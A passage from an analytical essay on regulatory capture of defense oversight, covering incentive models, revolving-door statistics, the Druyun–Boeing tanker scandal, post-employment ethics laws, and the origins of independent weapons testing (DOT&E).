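Here *R* is the overseer's reward for reporting, *p* is the chance of being caught hiding something, *F* is the penalty, *G* is the company's gain from silence, and *s* is the share of that gain that can reach the overseer.

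Suppose a tester finds a fault that would cost a company $50 million in lost orders. The company can pass on 2 percent of that, perhaps as a well-paid job in a few years, so silence is worth $1 million to the tester. (In the original model this corresponds to a λ of 49.) There is no reward for reporting. The chance of being caught is 5 percent and the penalty is $2 million, which makes the expected penalty $100,000. The tester comes out $900,000 ahead by saying nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show how far each kind of reform would have to go if it acted alone:

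| Term | In the example | Needed to deter concealment | Reforms that change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting | $0 | More than $900,000 | Promotions or bonuses for finding faults, awards for whistleblowers |
| Chance of being caught | 5% | More than 50% | Outside audits, a second team with access to the data, published results |
| Penalty | $2 million | More than $20 million | Larger fines, prison, loss of pension |
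| Share reaching the overseer | 2% | Less than 0.2% | Cooling-off periods, limits on gifts |
| Company's gain | $50 million | Less than $5 million | Smaller contracts, a second supplier, testing before large orders |

Hardly any official could pay a $20 million fine, so the penalty is a weak deterrent when few people get caught. Several modest changes together can make honesty worth more than silence. If the share falls to 1 percent, the chance of being caught rises to 20 percent, and reporting brings a reward worth $150,000, then honesty is worth $550,000 to the tester and silence $500,000.

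The reward for reporting can also be negative. If a tester who reports the fault loses a promotion worth $200,000, the advantage of silence grows from $900,000 to $1.1 million. Laws that protect whistleblowers from retaliation mostly bring the reward back to zero, which still leaves the tester better off saying nothing.

Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were uncommon. They put more weight on later industry jobs for regulators, friendships, campaign money for politicians with power over the agency, and an industry's willingness not to criticize its overseers in public. Their evidence on jobs came from Adams's book on the iron triangle, which quotes J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense. He warned that a procurement officer who was too strict with a contractor "might be damaging his opportunity for a second career." Studies of officers' actual job moves are needed to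 show how often they act on that concern. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a company might prefer jobs to bribes even if both were equally safe. Everyone can see a company hire a lenient regulator, so the next regulator knows that the company keeps its promises. They also found that a rule allowing such jobs only after certain kinds of report usually works better than a complete ban.

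In the model, an agency's power lies in hiding information, so only groups that benefit from Congress's ignorance gain by influencing the agency. In one version, environmentalists who want a polluting factory to produce less end up on the same side as its owner, because both gain when Congress doesn't know the factory's real costs. By the same reasoning, a company and a military service that both want a weapon fielded could each have a reason to keep a tester quiet, even if they disagree about the weapon's price.

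But the condition applies only to an overseer who has found something. In the model, the chance of finding the truth depends on the agency's budget, which Laffont and Tirole treat as fixed. A company whose allies cut that budget can prevent a test from being run, so it doesn't need anyone to hide the result.

### Weak, strong and corrosive capture

Carpenter and Moss edited their book after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when commentators were blaming capture for almost every failure of regulation. Under their strict definition, regulation must consistently or repeatedly move away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Benefiting from a rule is not enough, because the benefit could be an accident, a mistake, or a side effect of a rule that also serves the public.

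Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry pressure makes a rule less useful, but the public is still better off than it would be without the rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new rule and agency. Their book's case studies, which range from drug approval to transportation, all found limits on industry influence, and in the conclusion they suspect that strong capture is much rarer than weak capture.

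Whether capture of a safety check is weak or strong depends on how much people trust the result. If industry pressure causes a testing office to miss half the faults in a weapon, its testing can still be useful because it finds the other half. But if soldiers use the weapon more freely because the office approved it, the approval could do more harm than having no test.

Stigler worried about industries that obtain too much regulation. Weapons makers rarely want more testing, but they could gain from a lenient overseer. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which companies get rules or their enforcement weakened below what the law intended or the public interest requires. They think most of the plausible cases in recent decades have been of this kind. Corrosive capture also calls for a different remedy. Stigler's followers often concluded that the government should abolish a captured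 regulation, but if the industry's aim was to get rid of the regulation, abolishing it would give the industry what it wanted.

### Overseers who come to think like the industry

All these accounts assume that people trade for what they want. The law professor James Kwak thinks this leaves out much of what happened before the financial crisis. He argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that an industry can get what it wants from officials who take nothing and believe they are serving the public.

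He describes three ways this can happen. People trust those they see as members of their own group, defer to people of high status, and find it hard to disappoint people they meet regularly. Each has some support from experiments. On group membership, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. On status, researchers gave some players a "star," supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other players then offered the star holders more money in a bargaining game.

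Experiments like these show that such pressures exist, but not that they changed any decision about banks. Kwak's evidence that they did is mostly suggestive. In 2010, staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial company, where an executive mistook an official from an older bank regulator for one of the visitors. The official replied, "No, I'm one of you." The following year, the chairman of the agency that oversees derivatives said that more than 90 percent of its 475 recent meetings had probably been with large institutions or corporations. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, tends to attract people who already want to protect the environment, and many scholars believe industry has not captured it.

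Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where officials and industry staff are similar and know one another, where the industry has high status and a purpose that officials admire, and where the issues are technical and the public interest is unclear. Under these conditions, officials have to choose whom to trust before they can settle the facts.

The concealment condition is not much help when an official honestly reads an ambiguous test result in the company's favor. She is not hiding anything, so a larger penalty will not deter her, and a reward for reporting faults will work only if she recognizes the fault. She is also unlikely to notice the influence, which makes it harder to correct than an ordinary bribe.

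Cultural capture is also very hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes that its effect is hard to identify, since every regulatory decision has several possible causes and nobody collects data on, say, whose children go to school together. He also accepts that some of what he describes isn't capture in the strict sense. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to cultural capture as to any other kind, so a change in officials' opinions counts only if companies deliberately set out to cause it for their own benefit and the public lost by it.

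### What a proof has to contain

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to supply three things:

1. an account of the public interest that others could challenge and, in principle, show to be wrong;
2. evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry meant to cause the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

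It is hard to establish what the public interest requires. Engstrom (2013) argues that every claim of capture depends on a difficult comparison with what officials would otherwise have done. Kwak gives the example of a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal bank regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and the bank won. The rule looks like a favor to Citibank, but one can also argue that a bank that doesn't have to follow fifty states' rules can lend more cheaply. A bad outcome wouldn't settle the question either, because reasonable decisions can turn out badly, so it is fairer to judge officials by what they could have known at the time.

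To show that regulation has shifted toward an industry's interests, researchers often show only that an agency's decisions match what the industry wanted. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) lists other explanations for such a match, including ordinary political representation and cases in which the industry and the public want the same thing. A before-and-after comparison is better evidence, such as a draft report that found a serious fault and a final version that did not.

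Most claims of capture leave out industry action. Carpenter and Moss criticize the economist Kip Viscusi's reading of a federal limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Large companies stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had complied with it, and Viscusi inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to new competitors. He may be right, but American laws are hard to change, the limit may have been popular, and companies that have already paid for the equipment have less reason to complain. To show capture, he would have needed some sign that the companies worked to keep the rule, such as letters or lobbying records.

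The Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to meeting the whole standard. The board did not regulate airlines that flew only within California or Texas, and those airlines charged much less over similar distances, which gave critics a measure of what passengers were losing. Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, said at Senate hearings in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favor of the companies they regulated. Even so, Carpenter and Moss think proof that the airlines caused the board's policies is still lacking.

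The standard may be too strict if the best-known case in American regulation doesn't meet it. Philip Wallach, in his review of Carpenter and Moss's book, called their definition exceptionally demanding and wondered whether any case could meet it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss admit they may miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are currently the more common error. That may be true of banks and airlines, whose regulators hold public hearings and publish their rules. In weapons programs, secrecy hides both the test results and the conversations about them, so a lack of proof is weaker evidence against capture.

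The standard is also designed for diagnosing capture that has already occurred. Anyone who says that companies have captured the oversight of military AI should supply all three parts. Someone forecasting capture can start from the incentives in the concealment condition, but should then claim only that capture is likely.

### Four look-alikes

Four other situations can make an overseer too lenient with an industry. Distinguishing them from capture matters because they call for different remedies. A cooling-off period, for instance, does not help an office that has too few engineers.

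Deregulation may be something elected leaders promised rather than a sign of capture. Ronald Reagan and later presidents appointed financial regulators who, as Kwak notes, had openly favored looser rules long before they came to Washington. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation with voters' approval is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that an agency begins by itself, because voters can reverse it at the next election. But elections don't rule out capture, since an industry can buy a law as well as lenient inspection, and the truck limits in Texas and Louisiana also came from state governments. The useful evidence is whether the politician held the view before the industry's money arrived and whether the details of the policy go further than anything he told voters.

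A shortage of staff can look much like capture from outside. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks calculate their own capital needs with their own models, and in return gained new powers to supervise them. The commission assigned only a handful of people to the work and barely used the powers. An agency short of staff tends to depend on the industry's own figures. *A Theory of Soft Capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2017) models a regulator who saves effort by passing on less accurate information that the company has supplied free of charge. The company profits, though nobody has traded any favors. More money for the agency should fix a true shortage. But if the industry lobbied to keep the agency small, it captured the committee that set the agency's budget, and the inspectors may be blameless.

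Sincere shared belief is the hardest of the four to distinguish from capture, because cultural capture also produces sincere belief. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that changes in finance were making the system less stable. Donald Kohn, a member of the Fed's board, and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers both strongly criticized him, and the Fed did not change its policy. Many academic economists at the time had reached similar views about free markets through their own research. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says that separating cultural capture from "plain old ideology" was the hard part of his work. One could compare how officials with a lot of industry contact and officials with little judged the same evidence. If they judged it similarly, contact with the industry is a poor explanation for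 their beliefs.

A buyer may also be lenient with a supplier because it has no alternative. In Laffont and Tirole's model, even when the company cannot influence the agency, an efficient company keeps some extra profit whenever the agency's investigation finds nothing, because Congress cannot do without its product. If Congress could refuse to buy from a high-cost company, this profit would disappear. In January 2019 the Air Force accepted its first KC-46 tankers from Boeing even though the cameras that crews use to guide the refueling boom had serious faults. Most of its existing tankers were more than fifty years old, and its main problem was that no other company was building it a replacement. The Air Force disclosed the faults, which a captured overseer would have had reason to keep quiet about, and kept the right to withhold up to $28 million per plane until Boeing fixed them.

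## The revolving door at the large contractors

The revolving door is the movement of people between government offices and the companies those offices buy from or oversee. In the concealment condition, a later job is the obvious way to pass the overseer a share of the gain, since it is usually legal and neither side has to mention it beforehand. Many people make such moves, but the published counts measure different things, and none can measure how the hope of a job affected decisions in office.

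### How many people move

GAO has the best data because it can match the Pentagon's personnel files with tax records. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) found that 52 large contractors in 2006 employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials who had left the Pentagon since 2001. The companies' own records showed only 1,263.

GAO later repeated its count for 14 contractors and found that they employed 1,718 former defense officials in 2019 (*Post-Government Employment Restrictions*, 2021). All but 102 had been mid-ranking acquisition staff, such as program managers and contracting officers. These staff may matter more than the generals for safety scrutiny, since people in those jobs write the plans and manage the contracts.

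Hartung and Fisher (2023) wrote *March of the Four-Stars* for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a smaller American military role abroad. They describe the 1,718 people in GAO's count as senior officials and put the flow at over 300 a year. But few of the 1,718 were senior, and GAO counted only people hired after 2016, so the rate was closer to 570 a year.

The drop from 2,435 to 1,718 does not mean that fewer officials are moving to contractors, because the earlier count covered many more companies. These included Science Applications International and Booz Allen Hamilton, two services firms that together employed 506 of the officials and are missing from the later count. At companies in both counts, the numbers mostly rose, for example from 260 to 289 at Northrop Grumman and from 207 to 287 at General Dynamics. The five primes employed 1,304 of the 1,718. The 1,718 were, however,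 less than 2 percent of the roughly 100,000 senior and acquisition officials who left the Pentagon between 2014 and 2019.

*Brass Parachutes*, a 2018 report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), lists 645 instances of the top 20 contractors employing former senior officials, officers, members of Congress or senior congressional staff. A lobbyist for three of these contractors counts three times. POGO separately found at least 380 high-ranking Pentagon officials and officers who had gone to work for contractors, 95 of them at the top five. POGO works from public sources such as lobbying registrations and LinkedIn pages.

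Nearly 90 percent of POGO's 645 instances involved registered lobbyists. Hartung and Fisher cite a similar figure from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office as proof that former officials sell influence rather than expertise. The figure can't support that conclusion, because POGO looked only at the contractors' lobbyists, board members and senior executives. Its data would omit, for example, a retired colonel who runs a test range for Raytheon.

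Research that starts from the officials gives very different results. In *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations*, Levine, Barna and colleagues (2024) traced where former senior Pentagon officials worked. Well under 1 percent were registered lobbyists for the top 100 contractors. About 2 percent worked for the top ten, and about a quarter for the top 100. The researchers work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does much of its research for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's ethics office sponsored the study. The lobbying figure also excludes people who influence officials without registering as lobbyists. POGO notes that even Lockheed Martin's chief of government affairs had not registered.

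The share is much higher among four-star officers. Hartung and Fisher found that 26 of the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023 went to work for the arms industry. They defined this broadly to include part-time advisers, independent consultants and people at investment firms with large stakes in defense. Only five or six (their brief gives both numbers) joined one of the top ten contractors, while 15 became directors or advisers of small and medium-sized contractors, some of them technology startups.

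| Count | Result | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 data | 2,435 people at 52 contractors | Lobbyists at outside firms, smaller contractors |
| GAO, 2019 data | 1,718 people at 14 contractors | The same, and services firms such as Booz Allen |
| POGO, 2018 | 645 instances at 20 contractors | Anyone who is not a lobbyist, director or senior executive |
| POGO, 2018 | At least 380 people | Moves that left no public trace |
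| Hartung and Fisher, 2018–2023 | 26 of 32 four-star officers | Everyone below four stars |
| Levine and colleagues, 2024 | About 2% of former senior officials at the top ten contractors | Mid-ranking acquisition staff |

Later counts are smaller and less complete. POGO's *The Pentagon's Revolving Door Keeps Spinning* (2022) names 36 people who left the Pentagon for defense or related firms in 2021. Some joined several companies, for a total of 46 hires. People also move from Congress to the industry. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* counted 21 former members of the armed services committees and ten senior committee staff who had become defense lobbyists or contractors over a decade.

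Nobody can draw a reliable trend from this evidence because the government stopped collecting the data. Many former officials had to report their jobs with contractors from 1969 until Congress repealed the requirement in 1996, although compliance was poor. Since 2008 the Pentagon has kept a database of the ethics advice it gives to departing officials. It has never published the database, and the Pentagon's inspector general has repeatedly found it incomplete, according to POGO.

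### Going easy or showing skill

The usual fear is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. POGO quotes a 1983 internal Air Force memo about an officer who complains of high costs and poor quality: "no nice man will come to see him when he retires." Military officers feel this pressure more than most officials because they often retire in their forties or fifties and need a second career.

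But the hope of a job could also make an official stricter. A company that wants to hire someone who understands a regulator's methods will look for a person who was good at the work, and officials can show their skill by catching things others miss. The economist Yeon-Koo Che made this argument with a formal model in 1995. If he is right, barring officials from taking industry jobs would remove a reason for them to work hard.

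Studies of other agencies support both views. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) examined patent examiners who left government for law firms that file patent applications. These examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, and much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. Later inventors also cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker applications.

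Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed the careers of a few hundred Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who had worked on civil cases over false accounting. Those who later joined law firms that defend such cases had generally won tougher results than the other lawyers, measured by the damages collected, whether criminal charges followed and whether the case named the chief executive, though parts of the sample showed some signs of leniency.

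One plausible reason for the difference is that future employers can observe different things about the two jobs. A securities case is contested in public, so a win shows them the lawyer's ability. An examiner mostly works alone on routine files, and the law firm mainly sees whether he approves them.

A weapons tester is in a worse position than an SEC lawyer or a patent examiner. His results are often classified, so a strict report brings him little public credit, but the contractor whose weapon he criticized will know about it. An SEC lawyer who offends one law firm can apply to dozens of others, while a specialist in fighter aircraft has only a few possible employers, and the one he offended may be the only company that builds the plane he knows best. This makes leniency more likely in weapons testing than in securities enforcement. But a test report usually has many authors, so one lenient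 tester affects it less than a lenient examiner affects a patent. Contractors also have some reason to hire people who can find faults before the government does.

Neither study measures the effect among testers or program managers, and we can infer very little about its size at the Pentagon from its size at the patent office. But the studies show that officials' behavior can change with their job prospects, and that the direction of the change depends on what employers reward.

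Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator, and compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after that senator left office. POGO reports that revenue fell by 24 percent, or around $177,000. The senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about legislation, so the loss must come mainly from the lost connection. This is good evidence that clients pay for access, but it doesn't show that the access changed a law. A senator's office, where one person makes the decisions, is also easier to influence through a friend than a weapons program with several layers of review.

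### What investors expect

The best-known quantitative study of the Pentagon itself, Luechinger and Moser's *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2012), concerns share prices. They identified all 383 people who held Senate-confirmed Defense Department posts from the first President Bush to Obama, and searched for their connections to listed companies within two years of government service. They found 85 cases in which the government picked someone connected to a company and 85 in which a company hired a former appointee.

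For each announcement they estimated an abnormal return, which is the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain. In the standard model,

*abnormal return* = *R* − (α + β*M*),

where *R* is the company's return that day, *M* is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market.

When the government appointed someone from a company, the company's shares rose an average of 0.82 percent more than expected in one day. For a company worth $50 billion, that would be about $410 million. The effect was larger for the most senior posts and for appointments that surprised investors, and it did not appear in tests on placebo events. When a company hired a former appointee, the average gain was 0.79 percent, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

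So investors expect these connections to be worth money. They may expect favors, but they may also expect the company to learn what the Pentagon needs and build better products. Luechinger and Moser emphasize conflicts of interest, but in a summary for VoxEU they say their results don't measure the benefits of recruiting from industry or show that tighter ethics rules would be worthwhile. Investors can also be wrong. An earlier study of companies connected to Vice President Dick Cheney found no significant market reaction to news about him and his health.

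Most of the appointments in the study are moves from industry into government. William Lynn left Raytheon to become deputy secretary of defense in 2009, and needed a waiver because President Obama had barred recent lobbyists from such posts days earlier. James Roche, a former Northrop Grumman executive, was the Air Force secretary responsible for choosing the winner of the F-35 competition, and Northrop was a main partner on Lockheed's winning team. Nobody has shown that his past affected the choice, and there were strong technical arguments for Lockheed's design.

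Contracts are better evidence than share prices. Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So looked at federal contracts after the Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994. Companies with former Republican politicians or officials on their boards gained contracts, while those connected to Democrats lost them. Because the election changed the value of connections without changing the companies, the study deals fairly well with the objection that successful companies attract well-connected directors. But it covers contracts across the government and connections to parties, so it can't show whether a program manager who later joins Lockheed Martin had treated the company leniently.

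The literature on whether officers trade favors for later jobs relies mostly on individual cases, which are hard to interpret. Hartung and Fisher describe how General James Cartwright blocked the Army from canceling a surveillance balloon called JLENS in 2010, then joined the board of its maker, Raytheon, after he retired. This sequence is consistent with an exchange of favors, but also with Cartwright believing in the balloon and Raytheon favoring generals who believed in its products.

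General James Mattis pressed the Army to try blood-testing devices from Theranos while he led US Central Command, then joined the company's board for $150,000 a year. The devices didn't work, and prosecutors later charged the company's founder with fraud. Mattis said he had not known about their limitations. Army medical regulators outside his command had objected that the devices lacked federal clearance, and they did not drop the objection despite his seniority. The military never used the devices in the field.

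The campaign to save the Littoral Combat Ship offers clearer evidence of retired officers' influence. The Navy wanted to retire several of these ships, which had serious technical problems, and warned that keeping them would leave it "less capable, less lethal, and less ready." Retired officers who worked for companies that built or serviced the ships, or trained their crews, helped persuade Congress to keep some of them. One was the admiral who had run the program from 2011 to 2014 and had since joined Lockheed Martin. Members of Congress also had jobs in their districts to protect, so they may have been receptive from the start.

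### Darleen Druyun and the Boeing tankers

Darleen Druyun oversaw the Air Force's weapons buying from 1993 to 2002. In 2000, while negotiating with Boeing, she asked the company to find work for her daughter and future son-in-law, and Boeing hired them both. By 2002 she was handling Boeing's proposal to lease tanker aircraft to the Air Force for about $20 billion, a deal that fell through partly because Boeing had offered her a job.

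That autumn Druyun's daughter told Boeing's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, that her mother planned to retire and might be interested in a job. Sears and Druyun met at the Orlando airport in October and discussed a job at Boeing, although she had not yet withdrawn from the tanker negotiations. She joined the company in January 2003 at a salary of $250,000. Boeing fired both of them that November, after its lawyers found that they had tried to hide when the talks took place.

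Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy in April 2004 but at first insisted the job had not affected her decisions. After failing a lie-detector test, she admitted she had agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought right, as a "parting gift" to Boeing, and had given the company information about a competitor's offer. She also admitted that gratitude for her family's jobs had influenced her on other contracts, including a $4 billion upgrade of C-130 transport planes. A judge sentenced her to nine months in prison.

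Sears also pleaded guilty and received four months in prison and a $250,000 fine. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle the government's claims over this case and a separate one involving a rival's documents.

POGO cites a Congressional Budget Office finding that the lease would have overcharged taxpayers by nearly $5.7 billion. Druyun wasn't responsible for the whole overcharge, since Air Force leaders and friendly members of Congress also backed the deal. But one year of her salary was less than 0.005 percent of it, far below the 2 percent share in the last section's invented example. When a contract is this large, a company can tempt an official with a very small part of its gain.

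Her confession is direct evidence, which the other cases lack, that jobs changed an official's decisions. It also shows how long such an exchange can go unnoticed. A study for the Pentagon's acquisition office later identified eight more of her deals as irregular or abnormal, and questioned changes that had brought "less stringent requirements for the contractor" at higher cost to the government. Competitors, auditors and her own superiors had let these deals pass. Boeing's lawyers caught her partly because she and Sears had discussed the job explicitly and her daughter had written about it in emails, evidence that would not exist if an official had favored a company only in the unspoken hope of a later reward.

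### What the law forbids

Druyun broke a law that bars officials from working on a company's business while seeking a job there. A different set of laws restricts people after they leave:

| Law | Who it covers | What it forbids | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 207 | All former officials | Representing a company to the government on a contract they personally worked on | For life |
| 18 U.S.C. 207 | All former officials | The same, for contracts under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
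| 18 U.S.C. 207 | Senior officials | Trying to influence their former agency on behalf of others | One year |
| 41 U.S.C. 2104 | People in certain acquisition roles on contracts above $10 million | Taking pay from that contractor | One year |
| Section 1045 of the 2018 defense act | Generals, admirals and equivalent civilians | Lobbying on Pentagon matters | One or two years, by rank |

Suppose a colonel manages a $50 million contract for the targeting tool described earlier and then retires. For a year she may not take pay from the tool's maker, unless she joins a division that makes something different. She may never speak for the company to the government about that contract. Once she works there, though, she may advise the company on it, as long as she doesn't contact the government herself or reveal anything confidential. Because a colonel ranks below the officials the law treats as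 senior, she may also call her old office about a new contract.

The limits are even looser for the people who test weapons. The one-year ban on pay applies to officials who choose contractors, manage their contracts or approve large payments to them. A mid-ranking engineer who judged the tool's operational tests does none of these things. He could join the company within weeks of signing the test report, as long as he held no job talks while working on the tests. The lifetime ban would probably still stop him from representing the company on that contract.

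Senator John McCain wrote Section 1045 to cover former officials who plan a lobbying campaign without making the calls themselves. But according to Levine and colleagues, the Pentagon interprets the part about behind-the-scenes work as covering only efforts to lobby other agencies. A retired general can therefore prepare a colleague's pitch to the Army but not a similar one to the White House. When Congress passed the section, POGO observed that newly retired officials could still legally do a lot during the waiting period.

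Since 2008 many departing officials have also had to get a written ethics opinion before accepting pay from a contractor. Nobody systematically checks what they do afterward. Pentagon ethics officials told GAO of only a handful of reported violations by former defense personnel in a decade, but the inspector general doesn't keep count of allegations or confirmed cases. An independent review that GAO described in 2005 found that one of the Pentagon's largest contractors relied too heavily on employees to monitor themselves.

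Much of what critics object to is legal. In a 2008 study, GAO estimated from a sample of 125 people that at least 422 former officials could have been working on contracts that belonged to their old agency or command, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen. GAO said it had found no violations. The companies gave reasons such as that the cooling-off period had ended or that the person never dealt with the agency directly.

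### Whether cooling-off periods work

A cooling-off period could weaken a former official's influence, because some of his friends will have moved on by the time he is allowed to contact them. It could also make an official less inclined to please a company while in office, because the reward comes later and is less certain. Researchers have mostly measured whether the rules change people's careers, rather than either of these effects.

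GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* found in 1990 that the law at the time kept few Pentagon personnel from taking jobs with contractors. Today's rules mostly restrict what former officials may do in those jobs rather than whether they may take them, so the large numbers who still move to contractors don't prove that the rules have failed.

The lobbying research gives some reason to expect that a waiting period does reduce influence. If a connection loses value when the other person leaves office, a wait should help wherever people change posts often, as officers and political appointees do. A one-year wait would hardly affect a friendship with a career civil servant, who may stay in the same office for decades. There is almost no evidence on whether waiting periods make officials stricter while in office. Levine and colleagues accept that longer periods should logically reduce opportunities for improper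 influence. But they think loosening the rules they studied would make no perceptible difference to how fairly the Pentagon negotiates contracts, since other safeguards, such as competition and higher-level review, would remain. Those safeguards did not stop Druyun for several years.

The main argument against the rules is that they drive away good people. An engineer who takes a Pentagon post for two years may afterward be barred from some of the work she is best at. While in office, she also has to stay out of matters involving her former employer, even though the Pentagon may have hired her to work on them.

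Levine and colleagues tested part of this argument with personnel data and found no consistent effect of rule changes on how long senior officers and civilians stayed. They had no usable numbers on recruiting, so they relied on interviews, including with 20 current or retired officers and 18 current or former civilian officials. The interviews gave weak evidence that a few officers retire as two-star generals to avoid the longer limits on three-star generals, and stronger evidence that the rules make it harder to recruit civilians for senior and specialized posts.

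This deserves some weight, especially for technical jobs where the Pentagon already competes with much higher salaries. But many of the people interviewed were subject to the rules and had a personal interest in loosening them. The study also concluded that people decide whether to serve mainly for other reasons, such as family and a sense of duty. Interviews can't show how many candidates would have accepted a post if the ethics rules alone had been different.

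The Pentagon has nevertheless used the study to ask for looser limits. In 2026, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster* reported that the department's proposal for the 2027 defense act would drop section 1045's one-year restriction on one- and two-star officers and equivalent civilians. It would also end the limits on behind-the-scenes work. The most senior officials would still have to wait two years, but only before lobbying the part of the Pentagon where they had worked. A similar attempt failed in 2020.

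In Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*, critics call the Pentagon's reasons a "cop-out" and note that its current leaders, many of whom came from industry, could benefit from weaker restrictions. It is reasonable to rewrite section 1045, because it borrows its terms from lobbying law and has nineteen exceptions that former officials struggle to follow. There is less reason to weaken it. The Pentagon warns of an "adverse effect" on recruitment and retention, but the study it relies on found no measurable effect on retention and based its findings on recruitment only on interviews.

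## Independent weapons testing: how it was created and what it changed

Darleen Druyun's favors to Boeing raised the price of aircraft, but they are not evidence that a contractor got an unsafe weapon past the people who tested it. That kind of failure matters more for a forecast about AI. The best evidence on it comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. DOT&E reports its findings to Congress, so outsiders can often compare them with what the Pentagon then bought.

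### Taking the tests away from the developers

Until 1983 the Pentagon's head of testing reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also in charge of developing the weapons. Asman (1983) wrote in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that as a result the services often tested weapons against easy targets, lowered the standard when a weapon did badly, and shortened tests to save time. A congressional aide compared the department to students who write and grade their own exams.

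In 1972, Congress first required the Pentagon to send it operational test results before committing to production, according to *Acquisition Reform* (Rodrigues, 1994), a GAO official's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. But GAO found that the Pentagon's summaries left out or misrepresented some results, which made weapons look better than they were. The testers also lacked realistic targets and equipment to imitate enemy electronic warfare. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983) warned that the Pentagon was therefore fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would perform.

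The push for an independent office came from both parties. Gary Hart, a liberal Democratic senator, and William Whitehurst, a conservative Republican in the House, started the Congressional Military Reform Caucus in 1981. It grew to more than 150 members, according to POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*. Hart was skeptical of Reagan's military buildup, while the Heritage brief supported higher defense spending and warned that weapons of doubtful value were turning the public against it. POGO's predecessor gave reporters details of failed tests.

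Four senators wrote the bill: David Pryor, a Democrat, and the Republicans William Roth, Nancy Kassebaum and Charles Grassley. Senior Pentagon officials opposed it, as did John Tower, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Pryor bypassed the committee by offering the bill as an amendment on the Senate floor, where it passed 91 to 5 on July 14, 1983, according to Voteview.

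That margin probably overstates enthusiasm for the office. *A Bad Idea for Testing* (1983), an editorial in the trade magazine Aviation Week, complained that Senate leaders had accepted the office as a compromise, "at least for the moment," because they wanted to pass the defense bill before the August recess and save funding for the MX missile.

President Reagan signed the law that September, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was slow to fill the post. The first director, John Krings, took office almost nineteen months later, on April 18, 1985, according to DOT&E. He came straight from a large contractor, McDonnell Aircraft, where he had worked since 1956, mostly as a test pilot (American Presidency Project, *Nomination of John E. Krings*, 1985).

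### What the director can stop

The director is a civilian whom the Senate confirms. Under *10 USC 139*, the president can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. Before a major weapon goes into full-rate production, the director must tell the secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether they showed the weapon to be effective and suitable. "Effective" means that ordinary troops can use it to carry out the mission under realistic conditions. "Suitable" covers reliability, maintenance and safety, among other things, so a weapon that endangers its own crew will usually fail on suitability.

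The 1983 law left a large gap, because the Pentagon could build weapons at a supposedly low rate while it waited for the tests. It had bought more than 52 percent of the planned Phoenix missiles before operational testing was complete. According to Rodrigues, Congress responded by adding the current bar on full production before testing, giving DOT&E the power to approve test plans, and specifying what low-rate production was for. Yet GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (November 1994) reported that the Pentagon was still using low-rate production to buy weapons prematurely.

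Because the secretary can still buy a weapon that does badly in the tests, the director's power is greatest before they begin.

### The Bradley and the live-fire law

The Bradley is an armored vehicle that carries infantry into battle. In the mid-1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel working on tests at the Pentagon, wanted the Army to fire antitank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. The night before one test, soldiers replaced the ammunition with cans of water so the vehicle would not explode, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*.

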